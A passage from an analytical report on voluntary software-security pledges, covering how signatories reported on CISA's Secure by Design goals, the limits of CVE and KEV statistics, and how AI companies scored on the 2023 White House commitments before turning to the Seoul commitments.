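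A rule can also fail to protect the accounts it covers. *Secure by Design in practice* (McKerchar, 2026) describes a wave of password guessing against Sophos firewalls in June 2026. Sophos found no sign of widespread compromise, but its review showed that if an account had never been used, the first person to log in could set up its second factor. An attacker who guessed the password could therefore register their own device and pass every later MFA check. Sophos now emails the enrolment code to the account's owner. Before this fix, a report that Sophos enforced MFA on its firewalls would have been true, but its readers would have had no way to know about the gap.

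### Which goals drew numbers and which drew prose

Signatories reported by far the most numbers on MFA. One likely reason is that cloud companies process every login themselves and can easily count those that use a second factor. Signatories reported a few numbers on patches, mostly about automatic delivery.

None of these accounts gives a figure for default passwords, although a manufacturer can count them more easily than almost any other defect. Some signatories may have had a good reason. Sophos already prohibited default passwords and promised only to continue doing so, so it had no reduction to report. Microsoft mentions default passwords in a heading, but the text below is about people replacing their own passwords with passkeys. None of these companies reports how many older products with default passwords are still in use.

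Cloudflare is an exception in reporting percentages for vulnerability classes. Microsoft describes its investment in Rust, a memory-safe language, and a rule that all its applications must use the same login library, but it does not publish a count of the flaws these measures prevented. It does report that a new GitHub scanning tool helped secure more than 75 automated workflows in open-source projects and led to the disclosure of more than 90 vulnerabilities. This work is useful, but the number of flaws found does not show whether a class of vulnerability has become less common.

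Sophos chose to divide its firewall software into isolated compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one part cannot easily reach the rest. This limits the damage from a bug without necessarily removing it. The company finished some of the work within the year and left the main redesign for a later version, which had become the most widely used version by July 2026.

The evidence for disclosure policies and CVE records is mostly a document or a statement of practice. Microsoft states that every CVE record for its products now has both the root-cause label and the product label. Sophos promised to publish CVE records for all serious flaws its own staff found. In July 2025 it reported that it had changed its procedures but had not yet found a flaw that qualified.

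A zero like this could mean that serious flaws were rare or that the search was weak. A year later, Sophos was using AI agents, running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to look for flaws in its firewall code. The most serious flaw they found no longer affected current versions, and Sophos said it would publish a CVE record for it. This suggests that the earlier zero resulted partly from how the company had been searching.

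On the pledge's goal for evidence of intrusions, signatories mostly described their work without giving figures. Microsoft writes of "robust sensors and logs", and Okta told The Record that it now logs more types of event and adds more context to each. Google's *7 ways we’re incorporating security by design into our products and services* gives one number, that its cloud service can keep logs for 30 days or longer. But Google presents this as a product feature and does not indicate that the period has changed since it signed the pledge.

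Under this goal, Sophos had committed to making it easier for customers to move audit logs into other companies' security tools by July 2025. It missed that date and blamed the reorganisation after it bought Secureworks, another security company. It was also late with a feature for scheduling firmware updates, which it had promised by September 2025. McKerchar's 2026 update gave August 2026 as the release date. That update covers only firewalls and does not mention the audit-log feature.

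Sophos looks worse than its peers on these two points mainly because it had published target dates. In late 2024 McKerchar told The Record that the company had achieved the "core requirements" of all seven goals. The later delays don't contradict this, because the pledge requires so little that a company can meet it and still miss its own targets. Microsoft's one-year report lists no missed targets, but readers can't tell whether the company missed none or had none specific enough to miss.

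### Which changes the pledge caused

A company can truthfully list a security improvement in a pledge report even if it would have made the improvement without the pledge. One simple check is whether the company had started or announced the improvement before the pledge began on 8 May 2024.

Much of Microsoft's work fails this check. The company launched its security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, on 2 November 2023, six months before the pledge, promising to change how it developed software, protected identities and responded to vulnerabilities (Microsoft, 2023). Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, links the overhaul to high-profile attacks on the company over the previous decade. Microsoft expanded the programme on 3 May 2024, five days before the pledge, and tied part of its top executives' pay to progress on security (Microsoft, *Security above all else*, 2024).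 Computer Weekly reports that the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, also prompted improvements to the programme.

Microsoft's one-year report covers "the past 18 months" and presents the work as part of the Secure Future Initiative. About a third of that period came before the pledge. According to The Record, Microsoft had been adding root-cause labels to most of its CVE records since January 2024, and it completed a plan from October 2023 by giving customers the extra logs.

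The programme's best-known figures have little to do with the pledge's goals. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the company's effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. This figure doesn't show how much safer customers became as a result. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) adds that the company removed 6.3 million old or unused cloud environments and gave staff 98,000 hardened devices for sensitive work. Both steps protect Microsoft's own systems and benefit customers indirectly, but neither corresponds to one of the seven goals.

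Easterly nonetheless listed the Secure Future Initiative among the accomplishments of Secure by Design. She was writing about CISA's wider campaign, which began with the white paper of April 2023, so the dates do not rule out some influence. But the attacks on Microsoft explain the initiative better than the white paper or the pledge, which came after the initiative began.

The other large signatories also had relevant work planned or under way before they signed. According to Crow's post, AWS first announced in late 2023 that it would require MFA for its most privileged users from mid-2024 and extend the rule to other accounts during the year. AWS's security chief, Chris Betz, told The Record on the day the company signed that it was "well aligned" with the pledge. Google's October 2024 paper on its commitments focuses on what the company had "already accomplished over the past two decades",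 as quoted in *Google publishes roadmap outlining commitments to achieve outcomes* (Livesay, 2024).

Fortinet's account is harder to defend. The text on SDxCentral lists the removal of default passwords among "recent efforts" towards the pledge's goals, but according to The Record, Fortinet had already removed them before it signed. Cloudflare is a mixed case because it started tuning its tools to detect secrets in 2023 but added the stricter rules behind its published percentages in the second half of 2024.

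Some evidence suggests that the pledge changed what companies did. Okta's Bradbury said that "in the process of making this commitment" the company had found exceptions to some of its secure defaults and intended to close them. Okta then set a target of raising MFA use among administrators from 91% to 100%. This seems a plausible way for a pledge to work, because a company that has to describe its products goal by goal may notice gaps it had overlooked.

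Sophos provides the clearest case. After signing, it published promises for all seven goals, two of them with dates. Several were new, including passkey support and CVE records for flaws its own staff found. Sophos might have added passkeys anyway, since they were spreading across the industry. Its promise to publish adoption figures and its public admission that it had missed a date are easier to trace to the pledge.

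## Whether the pledge improved security, and what became of it

A company's report can show that it changed its products, but not whether attackers now break into them less often. The closest thing to an official answer is the *CISA Vulnerability Review*, which the agency published in August 2026. It covers federal fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (October 2023 to September 2025), and the pledge began about seven months into that period.

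### What CISA's review found

Most break-ins in those two years took little skill. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), the typical attacker was a criminal scanning the internet for flaws that were already public. In its announcement of the review, reproduced in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, CISA said that poor patching and the use of products their makers no longer support also contributed significantly.

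A few types of weakness caused much of the damage. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) lists six that CISA names. Three are forms of injection, including SQL injection. The others are path traversal (which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder), missing login checks on critical functions, and improper input validation (accepting data without checking that it has the expected form). Improper input validation was the most frequent weakness in both the CVE records and the KEV catalog. For two years in a row, it was also the main way CISA's own teams got in when they tested organisations' defences.

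The most quoted figure in the review is 41.5%, the share of KEV entries that involve long-known types of weakness. Press accounts disagree about which types these are. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that they are the ones once described as "unforgivable", a term from MITRE's 2007 paper. Help Net Security and Gale report that they are MITRE's "stubborn weaknesses", which have been on its top-25 list every year, or nearly every year, since 2019.

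"Stubborn" is almost certainly correct. Help Net Security and Gale both report, as a separate finding, that three of today's ten most common weakness types would have met the 2007 standard for unforgivable defects. Gale also quotes the review directly at several points. Lagonsin doesn't mention the stubborn category and seems to have merged the two findings.

The mistake makes software makers look more negligent than the figure shows. An unforgivable defect is a well-documented error with an obvious attack path, so shipping one is hard to excuse. A stubborn weakness is one that keeps returning to MITRE's list, and some of these, such as memory-safety errors in old code, are very expensive to remove. Easterly's count of ten unforgivable defects covered all 25 places on the list, so the finding about three of the top ten isn't a sign of progress since then.

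According to Help Net Security's summary, CISA argues that these weaknesses persist because of company culture and poor adoption of Secure by Design. Sachin Kode, a security executive quoted by Lagonsin, instead blames incentives, since "speed to market and feature pressure still win". His view is close to Anderson and Moore's account of why software makers underinvest in security. The review's data fit both explanations, as well as the simpler one that rewriting large programs takes years and a lot of money. A public promise that gets executives' attention might help a good deal if the problem is culture, but if the problem is incentives, it helps only to the extent that buyers reward it.

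### Why the review cannot grade the pledge

The 41.5% figure does not prove that the pledge failed. The data end in September 2025, less than five months after the first signatories' deadline, and the KEV catalog is poorly suited to detecting a recent change. Help Net Security comes close to treating the figure as proof when it complains that the review does not address why years of voluntary pledges "have underdelivered".

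One reason is that the catalog is cumulative. By Gale's figures, it grew from 1,185 entries in fiscal year 2024 to 1,422 in fiscal year 2025, so about five-sixths of the later entries were already there a year earlier. Gale's wording suggests that the 41.5% covers the whole catalog. If so, the figure is consistent with both complete success and complete failure. The share could have fallen from 49.8% in 2024 because none of the 237 entries added over the next year involved a stubborn weakness, or it could have been 41.5% all along, with no improvement.

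Even the new entries often involve old software. The security company Cyble counted 245 additions to the catalog in 2025. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that 94 of them were flaws disclosed in 2024 or earlier, and the oldest was a Microsoft Office flaw from 2007. An entry that old doesn't show how Microsoft wrote code after signing the pledge. Many of the flaws disclosed in 2025 were probably also in old code, since companies rarely replace a whole product in a year.

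Whether attackers succeed also depends on customers. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the KEV flaws detected in their systems, and that fixes were taking longer. CISA's review found that critical infrastructure organisations were patching faster than before, though still too slowly. Both findings can be true because they describe different groups. Even when a software maker releases a perfect patch, attackers can use the flaw for years against customers who haven't installed it, although the pledge does ask signatories to make patching easier.

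The vendors with the most additions to the catalog in 2025 included signatories (Microsoft, Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and Citrix) and companies that do not appear on CISA's list of 267 signatories (Apple, Oracle and D-Link). Microsoft's additions rose from 36 to 39. Additions fell for Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, which had signed, but also for Adobe and VMware, which are not on the list. No pattern stands out, and any pattern would be hard to interpret because attackers prefer widely used products and the vendors differ enormously in size.

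The catalog is also limited to vulnerabilities whose exploitation CISA has confirmed. According to Gale, the security company VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, more than three times the number CISA added to the catalog. An increase in KEV entries can therefore mean that attackers exploited more flaws or that CISA confirmed more of the exploitation.

The review does expose one weakness in the pledge's design. Signatories may choose which vulnerability class to reduce, and the classes that researchers report most often are not always the ones attackers exploit. Kode points out that cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people open, is very common in public vulnerability records but near the bottom of the list of exploited flaws. Memory-safety errors and command injection rank much higher on that list. A company could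 therefore keep its promise by removing hundreds of cross-site scripting bugs and barely affect how often attackers break in.

### Why CVE counts are no better

The total number of CVE records is an even less useful measure of the pledge's success. CISA expected good work on a vulnerability class to raise the count for a while. The pledge also encourages companies to publish records for flaws they could previously have fixed without disclosing them. Cable told The Record that Microsoft and several other companies had gone beyond the minimum, with Microsoft committing to file records for all vulnerabilities in its cloud products.

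A hypothetical cloud company illustrates the effect. In the first year, it fixes 100 flaws on its own servers and publishes records for 10 of them. It then improves its code, so only 60 flaws turn up the next year, and it publishes records for all of them. Its published count rises from 10 to 60 even though its software has 40% fewer flaws.

AI has since made the counts even harder to interpret. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 records by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, which attributes most of the surge to AI, compared the largest software suppliers' records year over year. Among companies that signed the pledge, records rose by 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 132% for Hewlett Packard Enterprise and 114% for F5. Among suppliers not on CISA's list, they rose by 181% for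 VMware, 170% for Apache and 157% for Mozilla. Chrome's increase is far more likely to come from a much better bug-finding tool than from the browser becoming more than six times as dangerous in a year.

CISA stopped publishing its weekly lists of new vulnerabilities in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). The agency now wants to help companies decide which reports matter most.

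The number of exploited flaws has also risen. *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a count by the small IT firm KBY Technologies, found 324 additions to the KEV catalog by 27 November, up from 224 in what appears to be the same period of 2025. Additions for Cisco, an original signatory, rose from seven to 22. These increases may reflect better attacks rather than worse software, since attackers have the same AI tools as defenders, and the count cannot distinguish between the two.

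### A study that could isolate the effect

To measure what the pledge changed, researchers would need a difference-in-differences design, which would compare signatories with similar companies that had not signed, before and after May 2024.

Suppose that signatories' new code had ten serious flaws per million lines in the year before the pledge and six in the year after, while the comparison companies' code went from ten to eight. Signatories improved by four and the others by two, so the pledge's estimated effect is a reduction of two flaws per million lines. That estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, which researchers could partly check with data from earlier years. If signatories had already been improving faster than the others by two flaws per million lines a year, the pledge had no effect.

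That possibility is a serious one, because companies that are already improving have the most reason to sign. Microsoft's overhaul, for example, began before the pledge existed. Studies of voluntary programmes in other industries face the same problem. There are at least two ways to reduce it:

- Compare early signatories with late ones. Both groups chose to sign, so they are probably more alike than signatories and outsiders. If Bright Defense's count of 367 is right, about 100 companies joined after CISA's list stood at 267, and their record before signing would make a useful baseline for the first 68. CISA's list doesn't give signing dates, so the agency or the companies would have to supply them.
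- Compare products within one company. Signatories such as HP and Netgear also sell physical devices, which the pledge leaves out. If a company's devices improved as much as its enterprise software, the cause was probably something other than the pledge. The test would miss some real effects, since the two kinds of product may share code and engineers.

The hardest part is counting flaws fairly. The AI tools that made the CVE statistics unreliable could help. To search both releases equally hard, researchers could run the same tool with the same budget on a product's 2023 and 2026 releases. They could then check by hand which alerts are real and count only flaws in code written after the company signed. Companies that never signed have little reason to open their source code to such a study, so the study might have to rely on open-source products and on programs that researchers can buy and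 test.

It would take much less work to study the goals that can be checked against public records. Anyone can calculate the share of a company's CVE records that include a root-cause label each year, for both signatories and non-signatories. Archived copies of websites show when each company published its disclosure policy. Such a study would show whether the pledge changed what companies publish, but not whether their products became safer.

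CISA could have tested the pledge most cleanly in 2024 by inviting companies in random order and comparing the first ones invited with those still waiting. It could still do something similar with a revised pledge by giving half of the willing signatories the new goals a year before the rest. Without such a comparison, the best evidence that the pledge improved security remains the handful of changes, such as those at Sophos and Okta, that companies can plausibly trace to signing.

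### The programme after 2024

The people who ran the pledge left before its first deadline. Cable left CISA in January 2025. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had led the Secure by Design work with him, announced their departures on 21 April, 17 days before the first companies' one-year deadline. MeriTalk reported that both went to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, to continue the work, while Cable co-founded Corridor, a company that sells AI tools for secure software development.

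CISA as a whole also lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, and the departures have continued. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

In late 2024, Cable told The Record about a third plan, in addition to the outside assessor and CISA's own progress reports. In the pledge's second year, officials would require companies to eliminate some of the "bad practices" listed in a new government publication. This would have been the biggest change of the three, because companies would have had to promise results instead of effort on at least a few points.

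None of the three appeared on CISA's pledge page in January 2026. The page had the original seven goals and the original wording about a good-faith effort. It linked to the list of signatories, their own progress reports and their statements of support, but not to any outside assessment or report by CISA. An assessor could have published a verdict elsewhere, but few customers would find it if the pledge page didn't mention it. The *Vulnerability Review* describes flaws across the whole market, so it is not the promised report.

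The loss of staff is an obvious explanation but may not be the only one. Signatories told The Record in 2024 that they appreciated the pledge's flexible format, so tougher goals or a critical assessor could have driven some of them away.

The pledge still seems to be open. In January 2026 its page invited companies to sign by email, and that July Bright Defense treated it as a running programme. The "Archived Content" notice on CISA's launch press release is weak evidence that the programme has ended, because agencies often put such notices on old announcements. The wider campaign also continues, at least in name. CISA's December 2025 notice, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), calls work on those weaknesses integral to the Secure by Design initiative. The 2026 review again asks software makers to eliminate common vulnerability classes and publish roadmaps for the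 rest.

CISA can order federal civilian agencies to patch the software they use, but it can only ask software companies to ship fewer flaws. The announcement of the review recommends the method in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which those agencies must follow. The method ranks flaws by how exposed a system is, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much damage it could do.

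### Two later efforts

On 9 November 2026 Lord and Zabierek launched the Software Safety Institute, a non-profit. They write that it will measure the state of software security, try to change the market forces and policies that shape it, and raise what the public expects of software makers. They argue that most current advice, such as to install updates faster, amounts to telling customers "to work ever harder to absorb the cost of defects they didn't create".

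In its first policy work, the institute joined Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology in responding to a government request for ideas on modernising the National Vulnerability Database, which the standards agency NIST runs. They argue that the database's real problem is that nobody is accountable for a record's quality when it is created, rather than the lack of processing capacity that many people blame. They recommend four changes that would give software makers that responsibility. The pledge had included much the same thing, accurate labels on every record, as a voluntary commitment.

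An organisation like this could do the job Cable wanted civil society to do. It is outside government, its founders know the pledge in detail, and its first listed aim is measurement. But Zabierek and Lord have not announced any plan to grade the signatories, and if they did grade them, they would not be fully independent because they helped to run the programme. The institute also has no power to demand data from companies, and it was seeking donations and partners when it launched.

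The other effort is the Collective Cyber Defense letter of August 2026, a new collective promise signed by more than 200 organisations, including Anthropic. The letter sets no deadlines or targets, so outsiders have no agreed measure for judging whether a signatory has fallen short. This makes it even harder to hold signatories to the letter than to the pledge, which at least has a deadline.

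## The White House commitments of 2023 and how companies scored

Ten months before CISA launched its pledge, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates the agreement to 21 July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had joined that September. Apple signed in July 2024.

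### What the companies promised

The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it, companies promise to:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, with both staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model;
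4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, including its limitations and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight commitments mentions hidden misalignment. The closest are a duty to test whether models can copy themselves and a promise of research into how models reach their decisions.

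Many of the duties in the July text apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that these duties didn't cover. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares a new model with the company's own best one. That made more sense for companies like Cohere, which could improve their models a great deal without overtaking OpenAI.

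Neither text specifies whether "current" refers to the day a company signed or the day it releases a model. If it refers to the signing date, the commitments would soon cover almost every large model, since most new ones are better than GPT-4 was in 2023. If it refers to the release date, they would never cover a cheaper model that a company releases alongside its flagship.

The September text is also looser in places. Companies have to red-team for dangers such as biological weapons only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they share information only as far as their contracts allow.

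Neither version has a deadline, and the White House did not appoint anyone to monitor the companies. The sixth commitment requires companies to publish reports on new models, and the first requires those reports to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. Companies don't have to report on whether they are keeping the other six commitments. The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues.

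*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the companies agreed to release model weights only when they intend to, but did not agree on how to decide when release is justified. Meta had already let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were more reluctant.

### How a vague sentence becomes a score

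Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

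In the seventh commitment, for example, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, to safety research, to privacy, to protecting children, and to managing the risks of AI. Wang and colleagues turned the first four into indicators and wrote a test for each. To pass the first, a company had to name its trust and safety team and show that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks.

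Google passed because its team reviews products before launch. Microsoft failed because the scorers found no sign that it had empowered a trust and safety team, though it had described a council on responsible AI. Both companies passed the other three tests, so Google got four points out of four (100%) and Microsoft got three (75%). Each point also counted for one thirtieth of the overall score, or about 3.3 percentage points.

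Companies can get the same score for different behaviour. Anthropic, Apple and Inflection all scored 50% on this commitment. Anthropic met the criteria on safety research and children, Apple on safety research and privacy, and Inflection on its safety team and children.

The scoring can also be generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues doubt that commitments this general mean much.

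### The results

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off, compared with more than 15 months for the others.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
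| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The three indicators are whether a company has security controls for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and a rule limiting access to staff who need it. A company can easily know whether it has these measures. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one.

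The 17% average counts Palantir as a zero. The study's detailed tables instead give Palantir full marks by default, because the scorers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. This raises the average to 23% and lowers the number of zeros to ten. Excluding Palantir gives an average of 18%, so the choice makes little difference to the conclusion.

Default marks matter more for the highest average, which was for marking AI-generated content. Eight companies got 100% there because their main models did not produce audio or images. According to the detailed tables, companies earned about 36 of their roughly 255 points on indicators that did not apply to them. They met just under half of the indicators that did apply.

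All 16 companies published what their models could do. Only five published tests for severe dangers, such as help with making weapons, and only five published the results of attacks on their own models. Wang and colleagues note that the market already rewards companies for describing capabilities. Erlei and colleagues cite earlier research on the same kind of selective disclosure.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for other companies. Membership alone earned a company two points for sharing information, which explains part of the gap. These points are worth less than seven percentage points, so most of the gap has some other cause.

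Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had reached similar conclusions in July 2024, after asking the first seven signatories what they had done and hearing back from six. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence that companies were sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws. Both assessments depend on what the companies chose to disclose, so the fact that they agree is only modest evidence that either is right.

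### What the scores can't show

A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises. It still got zero for red-teaming because it did not explain which risks the internal exercises covered or how it organised the external ones.

The commitments call for public reports only on new models and on the company's red-teaming and safety procedures. A company can keep most of its other promises without publishing any evidence, but failing to publish these reports is close to breaking the promise itself. The 64% for public reports is therefore probably the fairest figure in the study.

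Even that figure depends on the scope clause. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its main model at the end of 2024. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model that was probably not more powerful overall than the industry's best, so on a strict reading of the July text, Microsoft may not have owed any report on it.

Companies also have good reason to keep some information private, since a detailed account of how they guard their model weights would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without much risk. Anthropic, for example, revealed that it has an insider-risk programme, which seems unlikely to have made it easier to steal from. But outsiders can't judge how well the programme works from such a disclosure or from a yes-or-no score.

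The scorers did not always apply their tests evenly. To earn the point for red-teaming coverage, a company had to cover every area of risk in the commitments. Google failed because it left out the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems. Anthropic passed, but the scorers mentioned only national security, weapons of mass destruction, and trust and safety when explaining its point. This one-point difference does not change the ranking much.

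The study's largest gap is that it doesn't show what companies would have done without the commitments. Some of the work it credits was done before the commitments were made. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on a source from 2019, and Meta's two points for the eighth commitment are based on posts from 2022. A company that continues an old practice is keeping its promise, but the promise didn't cause the practice. The same problem arises with Microsoft's security overhaul and CISA's pledge.

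The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. Since both groups had plenty of time to act on the commitments, Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. If so, the scores partly measure which companies the White House approached first. Scores for the same indicators from early 2023 would have helped to separate what companies already did from what they changed after signing.

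### Three recommendations, checked against CISA's pledge

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. CISA wrote its pledge before they published these, but comparing the pledge with the recommendations shows where it is better designed.

Their first recommendation is precision, meaning a specific goal and a statement of what evidence is enough. The pledge does this well for disclosure policies and CVE records but badly for vulnerability classes, where a roadmap is enough. It still suggests evidence for every goal, so a signatory can tell roughly what CISA would accept, whereas the White House gave companies no such guidance on "protecting children".

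The second is to fit commitments to each company or its role in the industry. The White House asked all 16 companies for essentially the same things, and so asked companies that mostly do not develop models to protect model weights. CISA largely avoided this problem by limiting the pledge to enterprise software and making some allowances for cloud services, but its all-or-nothing rule still gives a ten-person start-up the same seven goals as Microsoft. Wang and colleagues prefer the White House's 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

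The pledge only partly meets their third recommendation, public verification. They suggest that each company publish a report after six months, listing what it did for each commitment and what it changed because of the promise. The pledge has a deadline and asks for public evidence of progress, but a company that made no progress does not have to report publicly, and no company has to explain what it would have done without the pledge.

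Companies' own assessments show why outsiders need to be able to check them. Meta claimed it met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report flaws, without stating that it covered the company's AI systems.

### Two promises about outside reports

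Companies seek outsiders' help in finding flaws under both the White House commitments and CISA's pledge. Under the fourth White House commitment, a company rewards them by setting up a bounty, contest or prize, or by adding AI systems to a bounty it already runs. Under CISA's pledge, a company gives them permission and legal protection but does not have to pay them.

The AI commitment is broader in one way, because it covers "unsafe behaviors" as well as security vulnerabilities. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison, a policy limited to security vulnerabilities might not cover the report, because the software may be working exactly as its programmers wrote it.

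It is weaker in most other ways. A company can restrict its bounty to people it has invited, forbid them to publish what they find, and keep the right to sue everyone else. Anthropic's invitation-only bounty and Inflection's closed pilot both earned points in the study, but neither would satisfy the pledge, which requires a policy open to the public. Wang and colleagues cite research by Longpre and others, who found that AI companies' protections for outside researchers were unclear and uneven, and that fear of legal action may discourage reports.

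A good policy for AI would combine the two. Anthropic now has separate routes: a public disclosure policy for security flaws, bounties that also cover the classifiers it uses to block dangerous requests, and an email address where users can report unsafe behaviour.

### Companies that signed both

Seven companies made both the White House commitments and CISA's pledge: Amazon (through Amazon Web Services), Google, IBM, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. The preserved copy of CISA's later list of 267 signatories includes all of them except Google, which was among the original 68. A June 2025 version of CISA's progress page has entries for AWS and Microsoft but not for the other five.

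| Company | AI score | Evidence on the White House commitments | Evidence on the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 67% | Watermarks on its Nova models' images; tests for weapons risks | Posts about MFA |
| Google | 77% | A watermarking tool; safety tests of Gemini; a bug bounty that covers AI | Its own accounts of work on the goals |
| IBM | 53% | Red-teaming results for its Granite model; nothing on protecting weights | No entry on CISA's page |
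| Microsoft | 73% | An AI red team; a bounty for its Copilot assistant; access controls | One-year report |
| Palantir | 47% | Work on privacy; nothing on red-teaming | No entry on CISA's page |
| Salesforce | 50% | Model cards (short public descriptions of a model); a count of red-teaming exercises | No entry on CISA's page |
| Scale AI | 40% | A test of models' weapons-related knowledge; no safety tests of its own Donovan system | No entry on CISA's page |

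Wang and colleagues also give Palantir and Scale AI a lower total of 37% each. A missing entry on CISA's page does not prove that a company published nothing.

IBM, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI all scored zero on outside reporting of AI flaws. They had also agreed, by signing CISA's pledge, to publish a policy for outside reports about their software. They may have kept that promise and still scored zero, since it did not require them to reward reports of AI flaws. But a researcher who found dangerous behaviour in one of their AI systems could not have been sure that the company wanted to hear about it.

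IBM and Salesforce also sell security services. IBM's include protection against insider threats, but Wang and colleagues found no clear statement that IBM used these services to protect its own Granite models. IBM may well do so, and could have clarified this in one sentence.

The other nine companies that made the AI commitments are not on CISA's list. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest scores. Both sell cloud services to organisations, so they could presumably have signed the pledge.

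### The commitments since 2025

President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the companies' commitments were separate and stayed in place. The official texts are now on an archived copy of the Biden White House website.

In March 2025 the commitments disappeared from the page where Anthropic tracked its voluntary promises. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the removal was unintentional and that "we continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments", as People of Color in Tech (2025) reported. He added that Anthropic was working on a fix.

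Wang and colleagues had cited this page as an example for other companies because it matched each of Anthropic's commitments to its actions. The July 2026 version still links the company's practices to several commitments, including the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and the White House's 2024 commitments on sexual images, but it does not link any practice to the 2023 commitments. An August 2025 version also links Anthropic's work on risk, security and public reporting to the Seoul and G7 commitments. Much of the work promised in 2023 continues, including red-teaming and reports on new models, but readers can no longer use the page to check it against the 2023 text.

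It is also unclear when the commitments end. Anthropic now has a separate framework for complying with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and other legal requirements. Companies could disagree about whether such laws cover substantially the same issues as their promises to the White House, and have therefore replaced them, or cover only some of the eight commitments. The White House never named anyone to settle such disagreements.

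## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks that followed

On 21 May 2024, 13 days after CISA launched its pledge, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to decide in advance how much danger would be too much, and to stop if they could not keep a model below that level. These promises were more specific than the general good practice the White House had asked for.

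### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed at first. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each of them undertook to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and check whether a model has crossed them;
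3. explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds;
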